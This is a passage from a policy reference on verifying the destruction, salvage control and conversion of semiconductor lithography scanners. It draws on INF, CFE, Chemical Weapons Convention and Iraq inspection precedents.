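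Salvaging parts adds to the cost of cleaning. NY CREATES, which runs a chip research centre in Albany, New York, has a *Policy for Equipment Decontamination* that requires potentially contaminated parts to meet the SEMI guideline before anyone reuses or resells them. The owner of a half-dismantled scanner would have to clean any salvaged parts to that standard, as well as deal with the scrap.

The source vessel is the dirtiest part of an EUV scanner. American workplace rules limit most inorganic tin compounds to 2 milligrams of tin per cubic metre of air, according to OSHA's *Tin, inorganic compounds (except oxides) (as Sn)*. One gram of tin, as fine dust or fumes, is enough to bring 500 cubic metres of air to that limit, about the volume of a large classroom. Sawing the vessel slowly with a coolant is therefore safer than using a torch, which would vaporise some of the tin residue.

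EUV scanners also use around 600 standard litres of hydrogen a minute, according to the vacuum equipment maker Edwards. Hydrogen can burn once it makes up about 4% of the air, so an open pipe at that flow could make 15 cubic metres of air flammable every minute. The crew would have to shut off the supply and flush the machine with nitrogen before cutting anything, and then ventilate it so that nobody suffocated in the nitrogen.

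The main gas hazard in an immersion scanner is fluorine. The laser gas is mostly neon, with some argon and usually around 0.1% fluorine, which is toxic and corrosive even in small amounts. Technicians normally pass the used gas through a filter that absorbs the fluorine, and they should do this before anyone opens the chamber. The American guidance on gun recoil mechanisms allows a technician to drill a small hole to release the pressure if a valve sticks, which is reasonable for nitrogen but a bad idea for gas that contains fluorine.

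The destruction itself creates other hazards. Crushed glass produces fine dust, so the press needs a cover and filters. Carbon dioxide lasers often contain zinc selenide optics, which give off poisonous fumes if they burn, and some infrared coatings contain slightly radioactive thorium. Strong magnets in the stages can pull steel tools out of a worker's hands. Chip factories already have procedures for many of these dangers. The *Equipment Decommissioning and Removal Procedure* at NY CREATES refers workers to rules on isolating power, handling hazardous waste and wearing protective equipment, and includes a sign-off checklist.

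### An illustrative procedure for an EUV scanner

The draft below is an illustration written for this reference, and no government or company has proposed it. It follows the short list and borrows two clauses, one on written confirmation and one on alternative methods, from the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*.

*Presentation*

1. The owner shall present the scanner fully assembled in the hall where it last operated. The assembly shall include the projection optics and illuminator with all their mirrors, the wafer stages with their mirror blocks, and the source vessel.
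2. Inspectors shall compare the serial number of each listed part with the maker's records.
3. The owner may keep all other parts, subject to the rules on salvage.

*Preparation*

4. The crew shall disconnect the power, flush out the hydrogen and remove loose tin from the source vessel.
5. The crew shall take out every mirror and mirror block. Inspectors shall weigh each one, together with any mount glued to it.

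*Destruction*

6. In an enclosed press, the crew shall break each mirror and mirror block until no piece of glass measures more than 100 millimetres in any direction.
7. The crew shall flatten the illuminator's facet modules to no more than half their original thickness.
8. The crew shall cut the frame of the projection optics through every mirror mount. They shall cut each wafer stage, and the source vessel, into at least four pieces of roughly equal size. The cuts in the vessel shall pass through the mounts for the collector and the droplet generator. No cut shall follow an assembly joint, and each shall remove at least 13 millimetres of material.

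*End state*

9. Elimination is complete when the pieces meet the limits in steps 6 to 8, the debris from each mirror and mirror block weighs at least 98% of the weight recorded in step 5, and both the owner's representative and the leader of the inspectors have confirmed this in writing.
10. The parties may agree on a different method that achieves the same result.

The numbers are guesses that the parties would have to test on real mirrors. A standard EUV mirror probably weighs a few tens of kilograms. Under the 100-millimetre limit, a 40-kilogram mirror would end up in more than 30 pieces, none of which a scanner could use. The illuminator's facets need a separate rule because many are small enough to meet that limit without being broken. The weight rule allows for some lost dust but would expose an owner who kept a large piece.

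Step 5 is the weakest because the inspectors weigh each mirror but cannot tell from its weight whether it is genuine. ZEISS has put aluminium dummies in some of its frames, and aluminium is only slightly denser than the glass ceramics used for precision mirrors. An aluminium dummy would bend in the press instead of shattering, but a cheap glass blank with the right outline and a thin coating would shatter convincingly, and the owner could copy the serial number. A state might keep six working mirrors for the price of six blanks. Requiring the scanner to print a test pattern just before the crew opened it would prevent an earlier swap, but only if the machine still ran and the inspectors never lost sight of the mirrors afterwards.

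## Witnessing the destruction and proving what was destroyed

Inspectors have to establish what a part is before it is broken and keep it in sight until the press crushes it, because a cheap blank can look just like a working mirror when it shatters. Inspectors of missiles, tanks and chemical plants faced similar problems.

### From notice to signed record

Under the INF Treaty, a state gave 30 days' notice before an elimination, naming the site and the expected dates. The other side gave at least 72 hours' notice before its inspectors landed. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* required an inspector to confirm and record the type and number of items immediately before work began, looking inside launch canisters if necessary. An inspector then continuously watched any stages due for burning until the fire went out. Inspectors could point out any departure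 from the procedure to their escorts. At the end, both sides confirmed in writing which items had been eliminated.

Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the American inspection agency's official history, counts 129 American teams that went to the Soviet Union to watch eliminations. Neither side could eliminate a missile or launcher without inspectors present, except for training equipment.

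CFE members had far more items to destroy and accepted less observation. A state gave at least 15 days' notice of a reporting period, which lasted 30 to 90 days. It listed what it would destroy, by which method, and which military units the weapons came from. Under the treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, any other party could send inspectors, and the host could not refuse them. Inspectors could stay for the whole period, but few did. A team usually came at the start, wrote down the factory serial numbers or put its own marks on the weapons, watched the destruction of one or two, and left. At the end, that team or another compared the numbers on the wreckage with its list and with a register the host had to keep.

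The Chemical Weapons Convention puts more of the effort into preparation. Inspectors first confirm the inventory and fit seals that reveal tampering. The owner submits its plan at least 180 days before destruction starts and should have the Executive Council's agreement at least 60 days before. If the owner and the Council cannot agree on how to verify the work, the OPCW rules call for continuous monitoring, with instruments and inspectors on site. A scanner agreement should copy that rule because it prevents an owner from escaping inspection by prolonging the argument.

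For scanners, it is probably best to combine the Convention's sealed inventory with the INF Treaty's continuous monitoring. The usual CFE practice of visiting only at the start and end would be too weak, because an owner could remove the parts from a numbered housing between visits.

### What inspectors argued about

American team leaders recorded only four formal ambiguities in 110 CFE reduction missions, all about whether the owner had presented complete items rather than about the destruction itself. In October 1992, a team in Poland found 43 T-55 tanks already taken apart and stacked. The Poles explained that the pieces were easier to transport and smashed better. The American team leader objected that his inspectors could not tell whether they were looking at tanks or a collection of spares. The inspectors recorded the components' serial numbers and watched the smashing for three days.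 Poland later switched to presenting assembled tanks.

Another team, in Slovakia, found that 10 of 38 armoured personnel carriers lacked the turrets shown in the treaty's reference photographs. The Slovaks said only one version of the vehicle had ever had a turret. The Joint Consultative Group later added a turretless version to its list.

Soviet inspectors had similar doubts at an air base in Arizona, where some cruise missile canisters were 20 inches shorter than the ones in the official photographs. An American escort told Harahan that the inspectors seemed to wonder whether the United States had more models than it had declared. They accepted the explanation and did not report an ambiguity.

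This kind of argument would come up constantly with scanners, because owners upgrade them and swap their modules. The inventory would need a record for every machine, updated whenever a technician replaced a listed part, rather than just a reference photograph of each model.

The INF inspectors' most serious dispute over a measuring instrument was at Votkinsk, a Soviet plant that had assembled SS-20s and was still shipping other missiles. American inspectors at the gate had the right to X-ray missiles inside their canisters with a machine called CargoScan. CargoScan was ready by early 1990, but Soviet officials raised concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape.

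On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. American inspectors watched it until 9 March, when the Soviet side took it away without an X-ray. Two more followed the same day. The inspectors had been able to look inside the first canister, and they checked the other two cars by hand. The American secretary of state protested, experts from both governments spent five days at the plant, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

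An instrument for checking optics would raise the same questions about who operates it and who keeps its data, and the parties should settle them before the first inspection. Inspectors at Votkinsk could fall back on opening a canister and looking inside, but visually inspecting a scanner's optics would tell them much less.

### Following a scanner out of the factory

INF missiles could spend up to 25 days in transit, and inspectors identified them at the elimination site. This was reasonable because missiles are large and hard to imitate. A scanner's mirrors are easier to imitate, so inspectors should start watching the scanner in the factory, while it can still print. The sequence below is an inference from the treaty rules and the engineering.

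On a first visit, inspectors would compare serial numbers with the makers' records and seal the housings of the listed parts. Seals on the projection optics should cause little trouble, since technicians seldom open that housing. The source vessel needs frequent service, so the owner and the inspectors would have to break and replace its seals together. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened the housing since it was sealed, but inspectors still need to know what was inside at that point.

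A test print would help inspectors establish what is being destroyed. Shortly before the final shutdown, the scanner would print lines close to its resolution limit on wafers that the inspectors had brought. The inspectors would have to follow the wafers into and out of the scanner, because the owner could otherwise hand back wafers printed on another machine. The inspectors could also compare the distortion in the pattern with the maker's records for that scanner, but only loosely, because technicians keep adjusting the optics.

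Inspectors must watch the scanner continuously after the test print. Shutting it down, flushing out the hydrogen and removing the optics would probably take days, so they would work in shifts and use cameras as a backup. Whenever a module changed hands, both sides would sign an entry giving the time, the place and the seal number. Destroying the optics in the same building would keep this chain of custody short. If the optics had to be moved to another site, inspectors would weigh and seal each crate before it left and check it on arrival. If a seal broke or a camera failed, they would have to identify the part again. A scanner whose optics failed that check would not count as destroyed.

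The debris also needs to be kept for inspectors. The CFE Treaty required owners to keep the listed parts for only three days after the reporting period, or less if inspectors had already finished with them. In October 1993, a NATO team arrived at Trencin in Slovakia to check the wreckage of 50 armoured personnel carriers. A Hungarian team had confirmed the destruction of 44 of them nine days earlier, and the Slovaks had since scrapped the remains, so the NATO team had no proof of its own.

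Mirror fragments take up much less room. At 40 kilograms each, the six projection mirrors from each of 350 standard EUV scanners would weigh about 84 tons, which four shipping containers could carry. The parties could keep all of the fragments under joint seal for decades.

### Whether a decoy could get through

If a scanner no longer runs or monitoring has lapsed, inspectors have to judge the parts directly. They can use several kinds of evidence, but a determined cheat could probably defeat any one of them.

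Serial numbers can reveal honest mistakes and crude fraud, such as the same number appearing twice. Service logs are harder to fake if the maker has its own copy. They should show when technicians last replaced a mirror and how much light the optics had lost, so a spotless mirror from a heavily used machine would need an explanation. For a scanner that ASML no longer services, the owner may have the only recent log.

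Inspectors can also record surface marks. Grinding probably leaves the unpolished back of a mirror with a random texture that would be very hard to copy. Inspectors could photograph a patch of it under a microscope when the mirror comes out of the scanner, and again beside the press. Matching pictures would rule out a swap in between, but the mirror could have been a decoy from the start.

An optical measurement of the surface is stronger evidence. The surface of a cheap blank would be off by far more than a nanometre, which a fairly ordinary interferometer should detect. A mirror that ZEISS had rejected during production might be off by a nanometre or less, so detecting it would take an instrument nearly as good as ZEISS's own.

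Inspectors can test the debris for decoy mirrors made of the wrong glass by measuring how much the pieces expand when warmed. Ordinary laboratory glass expands by about 3.3 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, far more than the materials in EUV mirrors. If warmed by 50°C, a 100-millimetre piece of laboratory glass would grow by about 16 micrometres and a piece of real mirror by less than one, a difference workshop gauges can measure. A cheat would have to buy the proper material for every decoy, which would cost more and leave a trail of orders, since few companies make it.

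| Check | Would it expose a cheap blank? | Would it expose a rejected or worn-out mirror? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serial number | Only a careless forgery | Perhaps, if the maker recorded its rejects | Easy to copy |
| Service log | Sometimes | Sometimes | The owner may have the only copy |
| Surface marks | Only if swapped in later | Only if swapped in later | Needs a genuine part at the start |
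| Test print | Yes | Only if it spoils the image | Needs a working scanner |
| Optical measurement | Yes | Only with an excellent instrument | Reveals the mirror's shape |
| Heating the debris | Usually | No | Tests the material but not the polish |

A worn-out mirror is a problem only if the owner has a better one that isn't listed in any inventory. Destroying the worn-out mirror still removes a real one from the world's supply.

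Several of these checks depend on the maker's records. For an ASML scanner in China or the United States, those records come from a company in another country. But if a state built the scanner at home, the maker and the owner answer to the same government, which could falsify both sets of records. Inspectors would then have to rely much more on test prints and their own measurements.

### Testing a random sample

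Inspectors may not have time to run detailed tests on every module. Suppose an owner presents N modules, D of them are decoys, and the inspectors pick n at random to test. If the test never makes a mistake, the chance of finding at least one decoy is:

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible samples that contain no decoys. If 5 of 100 modules are decoys and the inspectors test 20, they miss all five only if every decoy is among the 80 untested modules:

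P = 1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.68

A 68% chance of exposure might deter a government that expected severe consequences, but inspectors who wanted a 95% chance would have to test 45 modules. Imperfect tests lower the chance of exposure. If the test recognises only 70% of the decoys it is used on, inspectors who sample 20 modules will find at least one decoy about 53% of the time.

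Sampling is weakest against an owner who cheats only once. If one of the 100 modules is a decoy, testing 20 gives a 20% chance of finding it. One hidden set of projection optics could keep an EUV scanner running, so inspectors should test every set. Sampling makes more sense for wafer stages and other parts that are of little use without the optics.

The owner must not know in advance which modules the inspectors will test. The OPCW rules for sealed production plants let the inspectors choose which items on the inventory to examine. In a scanner agreement, inspectors could choose modules by lot after the owner had presented all of them. If they confirm that even one is a decoy, they should test the rest.

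### Protecting trade secrets

Much of what inspectors might learn belongs to companies, including ASML, ZEISS and the chipmaker whose factory they enter. Many of these companies' competitors are in countries that would send inspectors.

Under the CFE Treaty, host states could cover sensitive equipment during ordinary site inspections. They could also refuse to open any container with a side shorter than two metres, though they had to declare any treaty-limited weapons inside. That limit suited tanks, but a container just under it could hold any mirror from a scanner. An agreement on scanners would need a much smaller limit or no exemption for small containers.

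The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* is a better model because it was written for factories as well as weapons. Inspectors may request only the information they need and may not record anything unrelated that they happen to see. Their reports contain only facts relevant to compliance, and sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant. Staff must keep secrets even after they leave, and sign individual secrecy agreements that run for five years after their employment ends.

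Scanner companies would probably ask for more protection. Five years is short for a machine that can work for 30, and the OPCW accepts no liability if its staff leak confidential information. An agreement on scanners could set longer terms and create a compensation fund.

Inspections can also be designed to keep some secrets from the inspectors. INF inspectors at elimination sites could not take photographs. Their hosts took them on request, with an instant camera that produced a print for each side. For scanners, a measuring instrument could compare a mirror with the maker's stored data and show only "match" or "no match". Specialists in nuclear disarmament call this an information barrier. For both sides to trust the instrument, they would need to inspect it together and keep it in a store that neither could open alone, as the INF Treaty required for inspection equipment.

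The order of work can also protect secrets. Technicians from the maker could open the optics so that neither the owner's engineers nor the inspectors need to handle them. Inspectors would note the outline and weight of each mirror, watch it go into the press, and run their material tests on the fragments. They would measure an intact mirror only if the test print or chain of custody had failed. Even a small fragment keeps its coating and some of its curvature, which is another reason to store the debris under joint seal.

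### Iraq's unwitnessed destruction

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its longer-range missiles and its chemical and biological weapons under international supervision. Iraq declared only some of them. That summer it secretly destroyed many of the rest, which it admitted in March 1992. By then it had concealed about two thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and its entire biological arsenal. The UN Special Commission, which ran the inspections, spent years digging up remains and comparing them with Iraq's account.

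The remains helped expose false statements. The Commission's report, included in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), describes how laboratories found traces of broken-down nerve agents, particularly VX, on pieces of warheads that Iraq said had never held chemical agents. It also describes physical evidence at another site that contradicted Iraq's claim that it had destroyed 15 biological warheads at the same time. Overhead images could also reveal errors in the dates. Iraq said it had dug up and destroyed all the warheads hidden at Taji by 17 July 1991, but *Iraq Missile-Related Issues* reports imagery of digging there after 12 August.

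Proving that nothing was left was much harder. The United Nations report lists about 50 conventional warheads and seven Iraqi-built missiles for which inspectors had found no remains, and more than 500 tonnes of missile propellant whose destruction was not documented. Iraq had destroyed about 500 aerial bombs so thoroughly that inspectors could not count them. UNMOVIC (2005), the Commission's successor, concluded that the secret destruction had prolonged verification and removed physical evidence needed to establish how much VX Iraq had made.

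The best accounting was for missiles bought abroad. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, recovered Iraqi documents that listed the serial numbers of all 819 Scud missiles supplied by the Soviet Union. The group considered the accounting incomplete for only two. Iraq's declaration had apparently relied on interviews with more than 100 people instead of these numbers. For one of the two missiles, the evidence included a nozzle with a partly illegible number, which inspectors saw in the debris in 1992 but could not find in 1996. The group found no hidden Scuds. Iraq had probably told the truth about destroying its last ones, but it could not prove this for more than a decade.

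Suppose a state announced that it had crushed 30 EUV scanners a year earlier, with no inspectors present. ASML's records would show how many scanners the state started with, as the Soviet serial numbers did for the Scuds. Inspectors could weigh the glass, heat some fragments and examine the coating. They could disprove the claim if there was too little glass for 180 projection mirrors, but they could not confirm it even if the amount was right, because the state could have crushed rejected mirrors and kept the good ones.

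A scanner agreement should therefore keep counting a machine as existing if nobody witnessed its destruction. Accidents need an exception. The INF Treaty required notice of an accidental loss within 48 hours. The CFE Treaty let each state destroy up to 200 combat aircraft away from the usual sites by shooting them down as target drones, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction* says that the owner had to send documentary evidence within 90 days. After a factory fire, a scanner's owner could be required to report the loss, send documentary evidence, and leave the wreck untouched until inspectors arrived.

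## Keeping salvaged and spare parts from rebuilding scanners

After inspectors confirm that a scanner has been destroyed, the parts its owner was allowed to keep and any unused spares still exist. Someone could use them to repair, upgrade or build another machine, a practice engineers call cannibalization. The scanner industry does this openly and often, so inspectors could not treat every used module in transit as evidence of cheating.

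### How parts circulate now

ASML buys old scanners back from customers and reconditions the whole machine or its parts at sites in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States. Powers (2023), in *Revitalization through refurbishment*, puts the total at about 30 systems in a typical year, mostly from the old PAS lines. ASML also upgrades modules from outdated models and installs them in newer ones. A factory with an ageing scanner can buy a reconditioned part, which may be its only option if the original supplier has stopped making the part.

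ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives a reuse rate of 90% for parts returned from customers and from its own factories. The figure does not separate wafer stages from circuit boards, and small parts may well account for most of it.

All the machines ASML had refurbished by late 2023 were DUV systems, but some EUV scanners have already gone out of service. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) describes an ASML document listing 314 EUV scanners in use and 26 decommissioned. If each of the 26 had six projection mirrors, they held 156. Some of those mirrors may now be in other scanners and others in storage. An inventory that started with the 314 working machines would miss the mirrors in storage.

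Chipmakers and dealers also trade used scanners without going through ASML. China may also have a large reserve of unused scanners. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) reports an estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft that China bought up to 90 DUV scanners a year. According to Benchmark.pl's *Chiny wykupiły maszyny na zapas. Mogą mieć ich setki* (2026), buyers reportedly stored machines in warehouses. If so, those machines would be excellent donors, because each contains a full set of unworn modules.

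### Limits on parts and servicing in 2026

Exports of EUV scanners to China have been blocked since 2019. ASML says it has never shipped China an EUV machine, or any component or module specially designed for one (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). In June 2026, American officials told Bloomberg that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment to China, but they published no evidence.

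ASML says it automatically detects any EUV scanner that loses its connection or behaves abnormally, and that customers cannot move one without its help. This is good evidence about complete machines, which weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing, but weaker evidence about a two-ton set of optics from a retired scanner that no longer sends data.

The rules for immersion scanners are looser. The Netherlands has required licences for some advanced models since September 2023 and for ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i since September 2024, but it has not banned all sales. China has about 343 ASML immersion scanners, according to *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Huxiu.

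A bill before the US Congress would go much further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, covers all immersion scanners and their components. Under the bill, the United States would refuse licences to sell or service them in China and several other countries, except at existing foreign-owned factories. The bill defines servicing to include repair, calibration, refurbishing, software updates and training. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before the United States extended its own controls to their exports.

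The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in April. By late November, Congress was considering attaching it to the annual defence bill, with a vote expected around mid-December. The Dutch government opposes it and would ask Washington not to enforce it, according to Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*.

Two parties with an interest in the answer disagree about how badly losing the maker's parts and engineers would affect scanners. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, argues that ending service could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says, according to Huxiu, that other technicians could take over and that a cut-off would push China to build its own maintenance industry.

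Fouquet is probably right about labour, since technicians can learn to calibrate a scanner. But they would still need replacement laser chambers, which last little more than a year in heavy use. At that rate, 343 immersion scanners would need around 300 chambers a year.

### China's EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) and heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* summarise the investigation. China could not buy new EUV parts, so the project salvaged parts from older machines and bought others second-hand through middlemen who made the purchases hard to trace. According to heise online, the components came from ASML's DUV and EUV systems.

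Former ASML engineers worked on the machine under false names. About 100 university graduates repeatedly took ASML components apart and reassembled them to learn how they were built. One of Reuters' sources said the project would have been impossible without the former ASML engineers.

At the time of Reuters' report, the prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips. It was crude and much larger than ASML's machines. The main obstacle was the optics, because Chinese suppliers could not match the precision of ZEISS's mirrors. The official target for working chips was 2028, but Reuters gave 2030 as more realistic.

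The account relies on unnamed sources, and ASML's denial does not settle whether it is true. ASML could truthfully say that it had never shipped an EUV component to China even if a middleman had sent one from a scrapped machine in another country.

No later report appears to show the prototype making chips. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, wrote in August that it still had not made any. In October, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a separate EUV light source and said 90% of its components were Chinese. The light source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. Experts quoted by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can develop a viable EUV scanner within a decade.

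ASML's current source produces more than 500 watts, so 15 watts is about 3% of that. If output fell in proportion, a scanner rated at 220 wafers an hour would print six or seven an hour. No company could make money that way, but a scanner running for half the hours in a year could still help make roughly 40,000 large AI processors, on the same assumptions that gave 1.4 million for a normal one. It would need good mirrors and a source stable enough to run for months, and Langdao has not shown that its source is that stable.

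China has moved faster with immersion scanners. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), citing The Information, reports that a state-backed company in Shanghai has started producing them, with the first deliveries due this year at SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers. A month earlier, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) had suggested the mid-2030s as the starting point for predicting when China would make immersion scanners at commercial scale. That could still be right about scale, since James reports a Chinese production target of five machines a year, against ASML's 130. But a factory that makes five scanners a year also makes new lenses and stages, which could complete machines that owners had only partly destroyed.

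### How many scanners the leftover parts could make

A state can build only as many complete scanners as its scarcest essential module allows:

R = min (Sᵢ / nᵢ), rounded down

R is the largest number of scanners that could be built. Sᵢ is the stock of module i, including salvaged parts, spares and new production, and nᵢ is the number of that module in each scanner. "Min" means the smallest result among the essential modules. An immersion scanner needs one lens and two wafer stages, so a state with 40 lenses and 31 stages could build at most 15 scanners.

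Suppose an agreement retires 50 identical scanners and lets each owner choose which module to destroy. If 25 owners destroy only the optics and the other 25 only the stages, 25 sets of each survive. Someone who collected them could build 25 scanners, even though inspectors had correctly recorded damage to all 50. If all 50 owners destroy the optics, anyone rebuilding the scanners would need a spare set of optics for each one.

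| What the owners of 50 scanners destroy | Stock of the scarcest module | Scanners that could be built |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optics in 25, stages in 25 | 25 sets of optics and 25 of stages | 25 |
| One of four modules each, split as evenly as possible | 37 | 37 |
| Optics in all 50, with no spares | 0 | 0 |
| Optics in all 50, with 4 hidden spare sets | 4 | 4 |
| Optics and source vessels in all 50, with 4 spare sets of optics and 2 spare vessels | 2 | 2 |

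Letting owners choose which of four modules to destroy makes the result worse. If 50 owners each destroy one module and their choices are evenly split, at most 13 destroy the same module, so at least 37 of every module survive. For any split, the number of scanners that could be rebuilt is 50 minus the number of owners who made the most popular choice. CFE members could safely choose among several ways of destroying a tank because every method disabled the gun, hull and turret. A scanner agreement could also let owners choose their tools, but every owner would have to destroy the same listed parts.

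Inspectors need to know which loose mirrors a state has as well as how many. The six projection mirrors in a standard EUV scanner have different shapes, so each position counts as a separate module. Thirty spare mirrors could make five complete sets, or none if one of the six shapes was missing.

Salvaged parts can also keep a hidden scanner running. If N hidden scanners each use up one part every L years, a stock of S spares lasts:

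T = S × L / N

An EUV collector lasts about 18 months. Collectors kept from 50 retired scanners could supply five hidden scanners for 15 years, or about half as long if the collectors were already half worn. That is a good reason to control collectors, even though they are not on the short list of parts to be destroyed.

### Compatibility and alignment

The first formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that every surviving module fits every scanner. Suppose the 25 surviving lenses came from ASML immersion scanners and the 25 surviving sets of stages came from Nikon scanners. The formula still gives 25, but the two makers measure stage position with different hardware, so a team would have to redesign much of each machine. A more realistic method is to apply the formula separately to each group of compatible models and add the results. In this example, the total would be zero.

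The parties should be careful about relying on that lower figure. A good workshop could adapt some incompatible parts, as ASML does with old frames, and high-NA and standard EUV scanners share too many modules to count as entirely separate groups.

Alignment limits how quickly a state could use the parts, since outsiders might need months to fit salvaged optics in each machine. Two capable teams that each needed three months per scanner could finish eight a year, so 25 would take just over three years. The teams would probably work faster on later machines as they gained experience.

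Reuters' account of the Shenzhen project suggests that experienced people may be as scarce as parts. Inspectors cannot control what engineers know, and former employees can move to another country. The upper limit is therefore the safer basis for deciding how many spares to allow. Otherwise each party would be relying on the other side's engineers to stay inexperienced throughout the agreement.

### Four rules for salvage and spares

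The rules below are inferences from past treaties and from the way ASML already handles parts.

A **ban on salvage** would require owners to destroy every part of a retired scanner. It would also have to cover spares, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for dedicated spares, because owners could otherwise replace the destroyed parts from storage. Inspection would be simple, because any surviving part of a retired machine would be a violation.

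The ban would be expensive for owners of permitted scanners. If 100 of the 314 working EUV scanners were retired, the other 214 would need about 143 collectors a year. The 100 collectors in the retired machines could cover up to eight months of that demand. Older DUV scanners would also lose a source of electronics that no supplier makes any more. According to Powers, mature scanners make chips for healthcare, cars and telecommunications, none of which an AI agreement is meant to stop. The ban should apply only to parts from retired scanners, because permitted scanners depend on ASML repairing and reusing the parts their owners send back.

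If owners could instead **salvage unlisted parts**, they would recover much of that value, as CFE members did when they kept tank engines. This is safe while the listed parts remain scarce. But 50 scanners without optics are 50 nearly complete machines, and all of them could return to use if their owner learned to make the optics or found a supplier.

Scarcity can also change during the agreement. The MATCH Act covers components that no country of concern makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's, and it would require officials to review the list every year. A scanner agreement could copy the annual review, but when a state learned to make a listed component, the agreement would have to add other components, whereas the Act would drop that one. If a state began making good immersion lenses, destroying lenses would delay it less, so the parties would need to list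 more of the other modules.

Under **one-for-one exchange**, the owner of a permitted scanner would receive a new module only after handing in the old one, so the number of modules in the country would stay constant. The rule suits ASML's business, since ASML already takes back used parts for repair.

The obvious way to cheat is to hand in a worn part from a hidden scanner and install the replacement in that scanner. To prevent this, inspectors would have to match the old part's serial number to the permitted scanner's record and watch technicians fit the new part. They could also compare orders for parts with how much the permitted scanners are used. Ten permitted EUV scanners would use six or seven collectors a year, and four hidden ones would raise the total to about nine. An extra order or two in one year might mean nothing, but the same excess every year for five years would need an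 explanation.

Exchanging broken parts for new ones does not help when a replacement takes a year to make. The parties could therefore keep sealed stocks of spares for the surviving scanners, behind locks that neither the owner nor the inspectors could open alone. It is hard to decide how many spares to keep, because the owner could leave the agreement, break the seals and use any spare to complete a scanner.

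If 2% of 100 permitted EUV scanners needed new projection optics each year, and a replacement took one year to make, the stock would have to cover an average of two failures during the wait. Both the 2% rate and the one-year wait are guesses, and no failure rate for these optics is public. If failures are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events, and four spare sets would be enough about 95% of the time and five about 98%.

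A country that has agreed to keep no scanners should be allowed no spare optics, since it has no need for them and could use five sets to complete five of its stripped machines. The same five sets would matter much less in a country with 100 working scanners, where they could add at most 5% to the total. Where states keep scanners, the spare optics could be stored in a third country, which would protect them from a sudden seizure but add a shipping delay to every repair.

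| Rule | Risk of diversion | Waste and lost repairs | Main task for inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on salvage | Lowest, if it covers spares | Highest | Account for every part |
| Salvage of unlisted parts | Low while listed parts are scarce | Low | Watch for new sources of listed parts |
| One-for-one exchange | Low if serial numbers match | Low, but some repairs wait | Follow each old and new part |
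| Sealed stocks | Depends on the number and location of spares | Low | Guard the store and check withdrawals |

Different parts need different rules. A reasonable combination would be to destroy the listed parts of every retired scanner and any spares of those parts beyond an agreed stock. Spare optics, stages and source vessels for permitted scanners would go into sealed stores, and owners could withdraw one only in exchange for a failed part.

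Collectors and laser chambers need an intermediate rule. Owners should be able to salvage them, because permitted scanners use so many, but each part should keep its serial number and enter the exchange system. Pumps, handlers and ordinary electronics could be resold with only a record of sale. Some would probably end up in a hidden scanner, but other manufacturers can make similar parts, so tracking every pump would take inspectors a lot of time for little benefit.

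The combination works only if the parties start with a complete inventory of spares. States have good reasons to understate theirs, because an owner that declares ten sets of optics may have to destroy most of them but can keep any it hides, without penalty, unless inspectors find out. Inspectors could catch some omissions by checking delivery records from ASML and ZEISS for machines those companies made, but the records for a Chinese immersion scanner would come from a state-backed company. Inspectors would need to count lenses and stages at that company's factory as they were finished, because the parts would be much harder to find later in a warehouse.

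## Converting or permanently downgrading scanners instead

If engineers could alter a scanner so that it still printed ordinary chips but not advanced ones, its owner would lose less than if it were destroyed and might be less tempted to hide it. Past treaties allowed countries to convert tanks, chemical weapons plants, bombers and submarine missile launchers, with mixed results. Russia and the United States never settled whether the Americans had really converted some of their launchers and bombers or only switched them off.

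### Tanks that became bulldozers

CFE members could turn some of their tanks into civilian vehicles. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* lists six eligible models, five Soviet and one West German (the Leopard 1). It also lists 14 permitted uses, including bulldozers, cranes, fire-fighting vehicles and tracked icebreakers.

To convert a tank into a bulldozer, the owner first had to remove the turret and ruin the gun, much as in destroying a tank. The crew then cut away the top of the hull from the front plate to the middle of the turret opening, including at least the top 200 millimetres of the sides (100 for the T-64 and T-72) and the upper third of the front plate. They left the final drives intact so that the bulldozer could move.

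Other states could inspect this cutting, and the owner could not refuse them. They had no right to watch the hull being converted into a bulldozer, but they could inspect the finished vehicle. The tank stopped counting against the owner's limit after the cuts, though the owner had to keep reporting the hull until the conversion was complete. An owner that abandoned the conversion had to destroy the hull. The conventional armed forces could not use converted vehicles for any purpose.

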